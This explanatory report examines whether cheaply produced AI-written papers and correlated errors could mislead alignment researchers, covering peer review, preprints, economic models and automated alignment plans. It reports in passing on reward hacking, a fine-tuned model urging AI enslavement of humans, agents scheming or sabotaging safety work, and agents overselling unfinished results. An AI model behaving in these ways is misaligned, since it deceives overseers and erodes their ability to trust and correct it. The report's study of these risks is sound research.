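# AI-written reports and preprints and the reliability of alignment research

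## How alignment research is published and checked

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their makers and users intend. Most current work concerns language models, which are AI systems trained on text and able to read, write and grade documents. Some researchers test whether models deceive their users. Others look inside the models for the causes of deception, design training to prevent it, or work on the theory of goals and agency. The field is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also includes company procedures and public standards.

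Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the field is difficult because it has to prove that a system will not do certain things, even under pressure from hostile users and in conditions nobody tested. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of cases is a success by the ordinary measures of machine learning, but for alignment the other 0.1% is what matters. An advanced model might also hide bad behavior during testing.

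Alignment results rarely appear first in journals. Researchers post manuscripts online, companies release reports on their own models, and a lot of theory exists only as forum posts. Language models can now write all of these documents cheaply, and can also grade them. Whether a large number of AI-written documents would distort what alignment researchers believe depends on how results reach them and who checks those results along the way.

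### Gray literature

Librarians call documents of this sort gray literature. Their usual definition comes from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg and covers material produced "on all levels of government, academics, business and industry" that commercial publishers do not control. A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing is not the main activity of the body that produces the document. Schöpfel (2011) recounts in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* that Charles Auger described a mass of "half-published" reports in a 1975 book but adopted the term "grey literature" only in the second edition, in 1989.

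The definition of grey literature depends on how a document reaches readers and sets no standard of quality. Schöpfel wanted to add a requirement that a document be good enough for a library or repository to collect. In Schöpfel's survey, 56% of respondents thought quality was important to the definition, while 81% named the mode of distribution. Librarians have also disagreed about whether to include preprints and blogs, though most include conference proceedings, which are the main peer-reviewed outlet in machine learning. For alignment, it is useful to define the term broadly as research documents issued outside commercial and journal publishing, such as preprints, institute reports, company reports and forum posts.

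### The channels and their checks

AI companies publish research papers, blog posts and system cards. In a system card, a developer reports a model's tested abilities and risks. Anthropic's (2025) card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests before release, behavior around violations of the company's usage policy, "reward hacking" (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task) and safety in computer use and coding. Outside evaluators sometimes contribute a test to such a card, but no referee decides whether the card is published. Corrections are also up to the company. In September 2025 Anthropic corrected this card's figures for one coding test, four weeks after publishing the right ones in an addendum about a later model.

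Institutes publish in much the same way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, release reports on their own websites. Colleagues and invited readers may comment on a draft, and the institute decides when the draft is ready.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review. Preprint servers screen for problems such as plagiarism and offensive content, and usually post a paper within days. The rules of arXiv, the main server for AI, are somewhat stricter but do not require peer review. In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom described preprinting as a norm of their community. Their motives included visibility, fear that rivals would publish the same idea first, and impatience with a review system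 they thought flawed.

The Alignment Forum is a curated discussion site with no close equivalent in other sciences. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it opened under its present name in October 2018, and its founders wanted it to host established researchers' newest ideas and to bring in newcomers. It shares much of its content with LessWrong, an older and more open forum. Readers check posts after publication, through comments and votes, so how thoroughly a post is checked depends on who reads it. Someone may post a detailed rebuttal within a day if an error appears in a widely read post, but an obscure post may never reach anyone who could spot its errors.

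Conferences and their workshops do most of the formal peer review. Program committees assign each submission to a few referees, who read the manuscript but seldom rerun the experiments. Workshops generally review more lightly. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of two leading computer science conferences in which over a third of reviewers admitted searching online for papers assigned to them, so referees can learn of a preprint's reputation before they judge it.

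### How much of the field passes peer review

Nobody has a firm figure for how much alignment research is published, mainly because there is no agreement on where the field ends. The most useful count comes from *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 arXiv papers, 1,326 posts from blogs and personal websites, and smaller numbers of reports, transcripts and wiki entries. Output on the forum and arXiv together had grown from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400. Theoretical work tended to go to the forum and applied work to arXiv.

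Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually reach a peer-reviewed venue. If that rate held for alignment, about a fifth of the forum posts and arXiv papers in the 2022 collection would have passed peer review. But Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to find alignment papers they had missed, and it added 4,621 from arXiv's AI section. Including them raises the estimate to more than half, so the result depends heavily on what counts as alignment research. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the classifier was only moderately accurate and a forum post can be a few paragraphs long.

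Later counts have the same problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026) looks for safety research among 69,290 papers that ten peer-reviewed venues accepted from 2020 to 2025, so it leaves out forum posts and any preprint that none of the ten accepted. ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organization. That is 21% of its total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Reviews that define their scope clearly tend to include only papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed work, and its authors concede that this misses a significant part of the field, including the forums. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) leaves out anything companies shared in a form other than a paper.

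### One result from preprint to journal

The history of a finding called emergent misalignment shows how these channels work together. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly on matters unrelated to code, telling users that AI should enslave humans and giving malicious advice. In their conference slides, the researchers describe this as a coincidental discovery made while working on an earlier paper.

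*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, describes a training set of 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching.

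The preprint came out in February 2025, and Betley and colleagues posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong. A workshop version followed at ICLR, one of the three main machine-learning conferences, and the journal *Nature* received a manuscript on April 18. On June 18, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it. OpenAI's researchers trained models on wrong answers in other subjects, such as car maintenance, and got the same broad misbehavior. They also found a pattern of internal activity that drove it. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehavior of a fine-tuned one. The original finding meanwhile passed review at ICML, another of the main conferences. *Nature* accepted its paper in November and published it in January 2026, about eleven months after the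 preprint, along with a *Peer Review File* containing the referees' reports and the authors' replies. OpenAI's study passed review for ICLR 2026 under the title *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026).

A leading laboratory had therefore built on the result seven months before the journal published it, and that work tested the claim more rigorously than a referee could by reading the paper. Other researchers tested it too. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that an openly available model trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. It also reports that training on new datasets of harmful advice produced misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time and hardly any incoherent ones. The effect is well established, but its size varies a great deal with the model and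 the data.

Several of these studies share a weakness in relying on a language model to judge answers. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer for harm, and OpenAI also used a language model as judge. Such a score is an alignment proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can observe directly. In a later forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, researchers read through answers that their own evaluation had classed as misaligned and found many that did not seem misaligned. A judge that mislabels answers in one study will probably mislabel them in the next. Mistakes that recur because reports share a model, data, method or assumption are called correlated errors, and a replication that uses the original study's judge cannot catch the errors that judge makes.

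### What researchers hold in common

The claims that alignment researchers all cite are a commons, a resource that many people draw on and nobody manages alone. Few researchers could rerun the experiments behind most of what they believe, and anyone who makes an overall safety assessment, a combined judgment of how likely a model is to be safe, has to take many of those claims on trust. A false claim can therefore affect people who never read the paper it came from.

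Researchers share the attention of the people able to check claims as well as the claims themselves, but an hour spent checking one preprint can't be spent on another. Zhou and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of preprinting, because the daily influx overloads readers and spreads their attention thin. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimates that the AI safety workforce grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. For one week of March 2026, the editors of The Guardrail, a weekly digest of AI safety research, went through 1,075 papers and picked ten. That is nearly one paper that week for every person in McAleese's estimate, many of whom do not do technical research. Many of the papers were no doubt marginal to the field, but someone still has to look at a paper to find that out, and a serious check of one experiment can take days.

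### Errors before AI-written papers

The research literature contained many errors long before language models could write papers. The best-known measurement in machine learning is Edward Raff's 2019 report on attempts to reproduce 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without using the original code. The attempts succeeded for 63.5% of the papers. Some of the failures may have been Raff's own, since a correct paper can be too unclear to reproduce. In the same year, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 peer-reviewed neural-network methods for recommending products, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods could often beat six of those. Alignment experiments use many of the same methods, and many are harder to check because they run on companies' closed models, which outsiders cannot inspect and which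 may later be withdrawn.

Alignment has no such count. The closest is a pilot in which Navaie coded ten alignment papers for good practice. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie was the only coder, and with so small a sample the true rate of independent verification could be as high as 28%. The measure also puts new papers at a disadvantage, because they cannot cite replications that nobody has done yet. The February 2025 preprint on emergent misalignment would have failed it. Still, the pilot suggests that readers cannot expect to find evidence of outside checking in the paper itself. It gives no error rate, and without one nobody can say how much AI-written papers have raised or lowered the number of mistakes in alignment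 research.

### AI systems as authors

As of late 2026, AI agents can do most of the steps in an empirical alignment paper, at least where the problem is well defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four agents first search the literature and write a shared survey, with short instructions for reproducing each method. Other agents then propose and test their own methods, adding entries to the survey as they go. An error in the survey's instructions could mislead every agent that uses them.

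"Written with AI" can describe very different papers, and the difference affects what a reader should believe. A paper is AI-assisted if people did the research and most of the writing but used a model for help, such as with code or with writing in English as a second language. It is AI-written if a language model produced most of the text, even if a person edited it afterward. This second label describes only the prose. The experiments may still be excellent, and a person may have run them.

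A report is self-graded if its claim to quality depends on a score from its author, whether a person or a model, or from a model closely related to the one that wrote it. The journal paper on emergent misalignment is not self-graded, even though GPT-4o judged the answers of a fine-tuned GPT-4o, because the model was scoring experimental data and the paper's standing depends on referees and other groups' replications. An AI-written report stops being self-graded once its claim to quality depends on outsiders who have rerun the experiments.

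## Theory: how cheap writing could mislead careful readers

A large volume of AI-written research could mislead alignment researchers in two ways. First, bad papers could get past the checks and readers could believe them. Second, most of the papers may be sound, but readers could combine them wrongly, for instance by treating ten papers that share an assumption as ten independent pieces of evidence. Better refereeing would reduce the first problem but might not reduce the second, since a referee judges one paper at a time and could find no fault in any of the ten.

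Economists and biologists developed much of the theory with journals in mind. It applies fairly well to the conferences that review alignment papers, and less directly to forum posts and company reports.

### The cost of writing as a filter

Until recently, producing a plausible research paper took expertise, data and a lot of time. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that these requirements acted as a rough filter. They discouraged people who had little to report, and peer review, citation and the prestige of certain venues came to depend on that filter. Language models have made writing much easier, but in Ma's view they have not made checking easier to the same degree. The likely result is "epistemic pollution", a build-up of papers, many of them careless rather than fraudulent, that look like real contributions but that nobody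 can rely on.

Checking a paper is slow partly because prose obscures the structure of the argument. To find out whether a claim holds, a reader has to locate the evidence for it, work out the unstated assumptions, and confirm that the evidence supports the claim. Every careful reader has to repeat this work. Ma's remedy, a "blueprint" that sets out a paper's argument as a graph, is meant to make each check faster. A field can keep up only while the time per check, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the time its members have.

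*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) presents a model that explains why the burden of submitting a manuscript, much of it delay, filters for quality as well as reducing quantity. Authors have some idea of how good their work is. They submit to a leading journal only if the reward for publishing there, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, exceeds the burden of submitting. If the reward is five times the burden, authors submit when their chance is above 20%. If it is ten times the burden, they submit when their chance is above 10%, and the extra manuscripts are the ones their authors thought weaker. The model covers the submission of finished manuscripts, but the same reasoning applies to the decision to write one.

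Bergstrom and Gross also describe a feedback loop. When submissions rise, editors must ask more of their best reviewers or turn to less suitable ones, and reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, which encourages authors to submit more of them. Even a one-time surge in submissions can therefore have effects long after it ends.

Peer review can fail even if referees stay as accurate as before. As a hypothetical example, suppose a field produces 200 good papers and 200 bad ones in a year, and its referees pass 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. Readers see 160 good papers and 20 bad ones, so 89% of what they see is good. If AI then makes papers easier to write and the number of bad ones rises to 2,000, with everything else unchanged, the referees pass 200 bad papers and only 44% of what readers see is good. To get back to 89%, the referees would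 have to pass only 1% of bad papers instead of 10%, while reading 2,200 papers instead of 400.

The example assumes that AI adds only bad papers. If good and bad papers both increased tenfold, the share would stay at 89%, although the referees would have ten times as much to read. So the damage depends on how the ratio of good to bad papers changes, which can't be determined from a count of AI-written papers alone. Preprint servers and forums are probably more exposed than journals, since they check little before posting and relied more on the effort of writing to keep bad papers out.

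### Which papers readers check

When many more papers appear, readers may change what they check. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models this choice. An author's reputation is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct result is worth V to a reader, and using an incorrect one does damage D. The reader can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or spend effort k to check it and use it only if it is correct.

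Checking a paper is better than ignoring it when the author's reputation times V is more than k, the effort of checking. It is better than trusting the paper when the chance of an error times D is more than k. Readers therefore check authors whose reputation lies between k/V and 1 − k/D, ignore those below that range and trust those above it. With Kuhle's illustrative values of 1 for V and 2 for D, readers check authors with reputations from 30% to 85% when k is 0.3, and from 50% to 75% when k is 0.5. When k reaches two thirds, the range disappears, and readers trust everyone above a reputation of 67% and ignore everyone below.

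When papers take less effort to write, k rises even if each check takes as much work as before, because the same attention is spread over more papers. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks. In that limit, nobody reads newcomers' papers or criticizes those of established authors.

There is some evidence that referees already rely on reputation. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment by Jürgen Huber and colleagues in which referees judged the same paper with different author information. When the paper listed only a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection. The figure was 48% when it listed no author and 65% when it listed only a junior co-author.

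Both problems would hurt alignment research, because its forums exist partly to bring in newcomers and much of its most important evidence comes from a few well-known companies that report on their own models. Kuhle's model may understate the second problem, because reputations in the model are accurate. An author who earned a reputation through careful work and then started publishing unchecked AI output would keep that reputation for some time.

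### When acceptance stops meaning much

Journals, conferences and curated digests certify papers by telling readers which ones deserve attention. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) ask what happens to such a certificate when papers become easy to produce. They define its credibility as the share of genuine contributions among the papers that receive it. In the invented example, this share is 89% or 44%. Credibility equals N/(N + ψB), where N is the number of genuine papers, B is the number of bad papers that reach the reviewers, and ψ is the rate at which reviewers endorse bad papers divided by the rate at which they endorse genuine ones. In the example, ψ is 10% divided by 80%, or one eighth.

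Bichler and Gopal divide the bad papers into two kinds. Flawed papers have results that are wrong or made up. Marginal papers are valid and based on real experiments, but their conclusions hardly matter. Automated checks of code and consistency can remove flawed papers but not marginal ones, which have no error to find, so someone still has to judge whether the result is worth knowing. An alignment paper that applies a familiar honesty test to one more model could easily be marginal. As AI agents get better at running experiments, the balance should shift from flawed papers toward marginal ones, and investment in error checking would then relieve reviewers less than its developers might hope.

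In the model, authors also divide their time between substance and presentation, and reviewers respond to both. In the simplest version, certification encourages substantive work only if the weight reviewers put on polish, relative to substance, is below κ/ρ. Here κ measures how hard polish is to produce, and ρ measures how far polishing competes with research for the author's time. When polish gets easier to produce, κ falls, and so does the limit. Certification that used to encourage substantive work can then start to discourage it, even if reviewers give polish no more weight than before.

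Sensible reviewers won't necessarily correct for this either. Able authors tend to do better research and write better, so polish is still a clue to quality among genuine papers. In one of Bichler and Gopal's numerical cases, authors put about 6% more effort into substance with a journal than with a platform that offers only automated checks. Bichler and Gopal then lower the cost of polish by a fifth. Reviewers who use polish as a clue now give it more weight, and authors put about 2% less effort into substance with the journal than with the platform. Bichler and Gopal stress that this reversal requires polish to be far easier than research. The effect on substantive effort disappears if polishing takes no time away from research, which may be closer to the truth with current language models.

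Their most worrying result is that marginal papers can drive good authors away from a journal. The value of the journal's certificate depends on good authors seeking it, and they stop seeking it when it loses its value. Suppose 100 genuine papers could go to a journal whose reviewers cannot tell them from marginal ones. With Bichler and Gopal's parameters, 97 are submitted when the journal also receives 10 marginal papers, and 73 when it receives 40. At about 68 marginal papers, only 29 genuine ones are submitted, and a small further increase reduces that to zero. Removing the extra marginal papers afterward does not bring the authors back, because by then the certificate is worthless and no single author gains by returning.

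The numbers are illustrative, and the model does not show how close a real conference is to collapse. The collapse also requires reviewers to endorse some bad papers. If they never did, a surge in submissions would cause delays and drive some authors away, but acceptance would still be a sign of quality.

### Counting papers on each side

Someone with no time to read a literature may ask a language model what most of it concludes. This avoids the shortage of attention but creates an aggregation problem, which Kuhle analyzes in the second half of the same paper.

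Suppose a very large number of papers address a question with two possible answers. A share s of them adopt the answer that one AI system gives. The rest are careful papers, each of which independently reaches the correct answer with probability q. A summary of these papers gives the answer that most of them support. If the AI is right, the papers that adopt its answer add to the correct side. If the AI is wrong, the only correct papers are the careful ones that reached the right answer, which make up (1 − s)q of all papers. They form a majority only if (1 − s)q is more than one half, so s must be below 1 − 1/(2q). If careful papers are right 80% of the time, s must be below 37.5%.

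Kuhle then supposes that every paper must first pass an AI reviewer, which accepts all papers that agree with its own answer and accepts a dissenting paper with probability r. The reviewer is no likelier to accept dissent that is correct than dissent that is mistaken. When the AI is wrong, the accepted papers consist of the copies, s; the careful papers that made the same mistake on their own, (1 − s)(1 − q); and the correct papers that got through, (1 − s)qr. The correct papers are a majority if

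(1 − s)qr > s + (1 − s)(1 − q).

Collecting the terms in (1 − s) on the left gives (1 − s)(q(1 + r) − 1) > s, and solving for s gives

s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

With q at 0.8, the limit is 37.5% if the reviewer accepts all dissent and about 17% if it accepts half. The share s is measured before review, so a low r lowers the limit by removing correct papers from the count. Suppose 30 of 100 papers are copies and 56 of the 70 careful papers are correct. If the reviewer accepts all dissent, the majority is right. If it rejects half, only 28 correct papers remain against 44 wrong ones. When r is below 0.25, the limit is negative, and the summary repeats the AI's answer even if no author used AI.

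The limit also depends heavily on how often the careful papers are right. If they are right only 70% of the time, the limit is 29% with no filter and 5% when the reviewer rejects half the dissent. Many alignment questions are hard enough that 70% is the more realistic accuracy.

In a large literature, the summary is always correct below the limit, but as soon as the limit is passed, it is correct only when the AI is. When the AI is wrong, everyone who asks receives the same mistake, so researchers who compare notes will agree with each other and won't discover it.

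Kuhle calls the copies "AI-written", but a paper that reports a carefully run experiment in AI-written prose belongs with the careful ones. Kuhle also considers papers that copy the AI's answer only some of the time and otherwise report independent work. If they copy half the time, the limit for q = 0.8 doubles to 75%. The danger therefore comes from shared conclusions, and counting AI-written text would overstate it.

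A summary could give less weight to copies if they were recognizable. When copies make up 80% of the literature and q is 0.8, each copy must count for less than 15% as much as a careful paper. As the share of copies rises toward 100%, this limit falls toward zero.

Kuhle's simplest remedy is an unrefereed preprint server, because a summary of every paper would include all the dissent. By that reasoning, alignment researchers' habit of publishing outside journals is a protection as well as a weakness. But it protects only if the tools researchers use to find papers don't filter out dissent themselves. A recommendation system that ranks papers lower for disagreeing with its underlying model would have much the same effect as a reviewer with a low r.

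The model's assumption that all papers count as equal votes is too pessimistic. A good reviewer of the literature would give one strong experiment more weight than ten weak ones, so the limit would not apply to them. The model also assumes that careful papers never share a mistake, which is optimistic.

### How little correlated reports add

Most research lies somewhere between complete independence and copying. Two groups may run their own experiments but use the same dataset, or the same language model to judge the results, as several studies of emergent misalignment did. A standard statistical formula gives the number of independent reports that such a collection is worth:

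effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)c),

where n is the number of reports and c is the average correlation between their errors. The reason is that averaging removes only the errors that differ between reports. If the errors are independent, the average of n reports has an error variance of 1/n times that of a single report. With correlation c, the multiplier is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n, and as n grows it approaches c instead of zero. The effective number can therefore never exceed 1/c.

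| Average correlation of errors | 10 reports count as | 100 reports count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived upper bounds on how much information a decision maker can get from dependent sources, and called these bounds "remarkably low".

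Correlated errors can greatly weaken the evidence that a set of reports provides about safety. Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each new report, taken alone, doubles the odds in favor of safety. Ten independent reports would raise those odds to about 1,000 to 1, leaving a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. If the reports' errors are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, and all ten reports give the same reading, they provide only as much evidence as 2.7 independent reports, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 13%. Ninety more such reports would reduce it only to about 9%.

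Language models that judge the same material tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. In Kohli's simulation, the majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

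Judging short texts is very different from doing alignment research, so the figure of 0.39 doesn't transfer. The right figure would be hard to find, because measuring shared errors requires questions with known answers, and most of the important questions in alignment don't have them. An average correlation can also miss part of the problem, since a group of papers may depend on one another in ways that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal.

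### Overconfident safety assessments without sabotage

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, examine how both kinds of failure could arise in alignment itself. They consider a plan to use AI agents to make later, more capable agents safe, versions of which several researchers have proposed. Developers first build an agent and confirm that it is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of it then work with human researchers to assess the next agent. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy that agent, which helps to assess the one after it, and people hand over more of the research each time.

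Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues describe how honest agents and honest people could produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent might be scheming after all and sabotage the work, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, in which case the developers would at least know.

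The argument starts from a distinction between tasks with clear tests of success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, and "fuzzy" tasks, where experts may disagree about whether the work is any good. Alignment includes many fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is also systematically wrong. Nobody can safely put a powerful agent in a position to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers rely on proxies such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to decide what the proxy implies about the real system. Even routine work involves such decisions. For example, an agent that searches for bad behavior in a model must choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

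An agent that learned from flawed human judgments will tend to reproduce the flaws in its papers, and the people who review its work are likely to miss them because their own judgment has the same flaws. Combining papers that are individually correct can also lead to mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, and that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. A reader who treats the papers as independent evidence would conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But if the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten may be invalid.

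A calculation with invented numbers shows the possible effect. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the agent is scheming and thinks there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong. Suppose also that the papers would always detect scheming if the theory were right, and would be reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming if it were wrong. After ten reassuring papers, the reader should still see a 9% chance that the agent is scheming. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would not change that figure, but one good test of the theory could change it a lot.

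Human researchers make errors of both kinds too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect worse from agents, and the first is optimization pressure. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so it removes the mistakes judges can recognize and leaves those they tend to miss. The second reason is that agents make unfamiliar mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake few human researchers would make and few reviewers would think to look for.

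Third, agents' errors are correlated, because copies of one agent have the same weights and training data, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Fourth, agents can produce so much research that an assessment may draw on far more papers than it would today, with more hidden connections among them and less time to review each one. Fifth, an alignment solution for highly capable systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

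Some of these reasons have more support than others. Correlation and volume follow from how developers build and run agents now. The argument from optimization pressure is plausible wherever developers train agents on human approval, but it matters less where they train on objective tests. The fifth reason concerns systems that don't yet exist. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors made by today's research agents, such as overselling unfinished work, are fairly easy to catch. Their paper includes no experiment comparing agents' errors with people's, so it shows how the plan could fail but not how likely that failure is.

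Scientists have usually corrected shared mistakes through further testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on the same process, because the test that exposes an overconfident assessment may be the deployment of a dangerous system. This argument is stronger for future systems than for current ones, because researchers who misjudge a present-day chatbot can generally discover the mistake from its behavior and correct it without intolerable harm.

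To make the evidence easier to combine, people could have an agent choose a few key papers for them to study closely. They would have fewer connections to keep track of, but their assessment would then depend on the agent's judgment about which papers matter, which is another fuzzy task.

### Objections

AI that writes better papers may also check papers better. Kuhle's model makes this objection precise, because the range of authors who get checked depends only on readers' total attention, multiplied by the effort of writing a paper and divided by the attention needed to check one. If AI reduces the attention needed for checking by a larger factor than the effort of writing, the range widens and newcomers find readers again. In one of Kuhle's illustrations, writing takes half as much effort as before and checking takes a quarter as much attention, so readers who previously had to ration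 their attention can check every paper.

Ma doubts that better AI will be enough. Paper mills and hurried authors can go on using cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. A better writing system also lets one person produce many more papers, each of which still has to be checked separately. The second point seems weaker, because a checking program can run on thousands of papers at once, and people who trust its results can share them instead of each repeating the work. But this only helps if the program is accurate, and Ma cites benchmarks on which automated checkers missed too many serious errors to serve as a filter.

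For claims with a definite test, the objection may well succeed. A computer can verify a formal proof, and an agent can rerun an experiment from its code. Checking whether the experiment measured honesty is harder to automate, because developers lack reliable answers for training or grading a checker. Bowkis and colleagues describe two possible approaches. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break a hard judgment into parts that people can assess. They consider neither ready, and existing methods for the second lack a way to combine the parts when the uncertainties are correlated. A checker that uses the same model as the author may also miss the same errors.

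Another objection is that human researchers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and list human reviewers' shared biases among their sources of correlated error. Kohli's data allow a rough comparison. On three sets of questions, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges and the human annotators to 4.0 to 5.8, so people's errors were also correlated, but less so. The comparison favors people, however, because the correct answer was whatever most human annotators chose, so a bias that most of them shared would not have counted as an error.

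If agents make different mistakes from people, a mixture of human and AI research may be more informative than the same amount of either alone. Suppose the errors in human reports have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, and those in AI reports 0.5. Ten human reports then count as 2.7 independent ones, and ten AI reports as 1.8. Five of each count as 3.8 if there is no correlation between the two groups. The advantage over ten human reports disappears if the correlation between human and AI errors exceeds 0.22, which is quite possible because language models learn from human writing and human approval. Still, this reasoning suggests that replacing human research with AI research is riskier than adding AI research to it.

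Finally, a paper that may be wrong can still be worth using. Kuhle's model implies that using an unchecked paper is worthwhile on average when its chance of being correct is at least D/(V + D), where V is the benefit of a correct result and D is the harm of a wrong one. If the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%. In the earlier example, the literature that is 89% correct easily meets this threshold, and the one that is 44% correct falls just short. But the harm depends on what the reader wants the paper for. A researcher looking for ideas to test may lose only an afternoon to a bad one. If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, the threshold drops to 20%, and even the literature that is 44% correct is well worth using.

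A developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs more certainty. If false reassurance would do nine times as much harm as correct reassurance does good, a paper must have a 90% chance of being correct, and even the cleaner literature falls slightly short. The calculation also treats each paper separately, while a safety assessment depends on many of them. Papers that share an error are wrong together, so a literature in which the average paper is worth reading can still lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

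## Counts of AI-written papers

The harm from easily produced writing depends on how many papers appear and how many of them a language model wrote. The first number is public for arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions thus roughly doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate of about 10% a year, arXiv would have received roughly 25,000 in September 2026, some 15,000 fewer than it did. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although arXiv had just limited each submitter to two papers a month.

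Avasthi (2026) reports more than sixfold growth in arXiv's artificial intelligence category over the same two years. Some of that growth may be relabeling, since authors choose a category when they submit. A 404 Media news report (Gault, 2026) applies the sixfold figure to all of computer science, which can't be right. arXiv posted about 8,700 computer science papers a month in 2024, and six times that is more than the whole server now receives.

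The number of papers about AI safety has also grown. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a project published on LessWrong, used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, by title and abstract. It classed 9 papers as AI safety in 2019, 101 in 2023, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS 2026. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. *Whose Safety?* used a similar method at ten venues and found that the share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a much broader definition and counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with 312% growth over the period.

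These figures count papers by subject, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the organizations and funders that specialize in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the LessWrong project were linked to a dedicated safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment research is AI-written, so this report has to rely on estimates for computer science.

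### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Language models use some words much more often than people do, and a shift toward those words across thousands of papers shows roughly how many authors have used a model. Weixin Liang and colleagues developed one such method, called Alpha, in 2024 to study conference peer reviews. It starts from two sets of texts, one that people wrote before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and one that a language model wrote for the same purpose. The method records how often each adjective occurs in each set, then treats a new collection as a mixture in which an unknown share α came from the model. If an adjective occurs in a fraction p of the human texts and q of the AI-written ones, it should occur in a fraction

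(1 − α)p + αq

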